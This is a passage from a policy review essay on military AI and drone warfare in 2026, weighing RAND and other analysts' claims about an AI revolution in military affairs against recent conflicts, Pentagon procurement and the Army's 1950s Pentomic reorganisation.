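Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues were more optimistic in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (2026), arguing that large quantities of cheap, adaptable drones could allow the United States to deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces. This is plausible for Taiwan in particular. American and Taiwanese forces could stop an invasion by sinking enough transports, which are much easier targets than drones, so they would not have to match China drone for drone. However, they would need the drones close to the strait before the fighting began, because production that caught up in the second year of the war would be too late to stop the landing.

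Researchers at RAND (2026) examined Chinese military publications and statements up to mid-2025 and found that the People's Liberation Army treats AI as central to "intelligentization", a top priority of Xi Jinping. The army hopes to match or surpass the US military by mid-century. If Burdette's group is right about mission command, the Communist Party's tight control over military officers could keep China from getting the full benefit of AI.

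### Has the revolution arrived?

Analysts call it a revolution in military affairs when new technology changes warfare so deeply that armed forces have to fight and organise differently. In *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels examined American and Chinese military AI for four elements of such a revolution: technological change, the evolution of military systems, new ways of operating and organisational adaptation. Daniels concluded that AI was more likely in the near term to complete an older revolution than to start its own. That older revolution, which specialists call reconnaissance-strike, links sensors to precision weapons so that an army can quickly hit whatever it finds. Writing for Lawfare, Daniels defended the concept of military revolutions against the impression that it belongs to the 1990s, when enthusiasts promised that technology would lift the fog of war.

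Daniels was judging the near term, while the RAND authors assume AI so capable that human brainpower no longer limits an army, so they disagree less about timing than the word "revolution" suggests. Both also treat organisation as part of the problem. They differ more over whether hiders or finders will benefit. If AI completes the reconnaissance-strike revolution, finders gain, but the RAND authors expect hiders to regain much of that advantage.

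So far, the fighting in 2026 fits Daniels's forecast better. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They think the campaign made clear that AI is now central to American warfighting, but Maven mainly speeds up the existing work of finding and striking targets. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, reported that 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI service. That figure shows how widely staff have adopted AI, but not whether units fight differently. The RAND authors have better support on quantity. Iran used cheap drones and missiles against economic targets to raise the cost of the war for a far stronger opponent, and many Ukrainian drones can now steer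 themselves over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts off the pilot. Neither development began with the Iran war, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out. The war also offers little evidence about deception or command in a contest between equals, because Iran could not threaten American forces as China could.

Even if the RAND authors are right about mass, the Pentagon still has to obtain it. The Pentagon's AI office acknowledged in a solicitation for Swarm Forge, a programme for cheap drone swarms, that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use such robots together in large numbers. The website Live in the Future contrasts Swarm Forge with a Pentagon programme that buys 30 premium drones for $1 billion. Each of those drones costs about $33 million, and a commander who is reluctant to lose one will not use it as the RAND authors intend.

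In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) used autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight bottlenecks that the armed forces would have to overcome. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argued that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological. Ruzic said that shortages push adversaries toward choices that make their weapons deadlier, while Western procurement has enough money to avoid such choices. Ruzic's evidence includes strikes by Russia's Lancet, a drone that loiters over an area and then dives into a target. Ruzic proposed five reforms that officials and commanders could make under their existing authority. That is encouraging for Burdette's advice, but recommendations may not be enough to move officials who haven't used the authority they already have.

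Reorganising too soon is also dangerous. In the 1950s the US Army rebuilt its divisions for a nuclear battlefield, calling the new structure the Pentomic design. The new battle groups were too small to keep fighting for long, and the command posts were too scattered to direct them. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the transformation took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for real missions in the meantime. The RAND paper warns that militaries which merely add AI to existing methods will lose to those that rethink everything, but the Pentomic Army did rethink everything, for a war that never came. The United States could first buy decoys, safer code and cheap drones, which would be useful to the forces it already has, and wait to give up ships and fighters until the drones have done the same work in realistic exercises.
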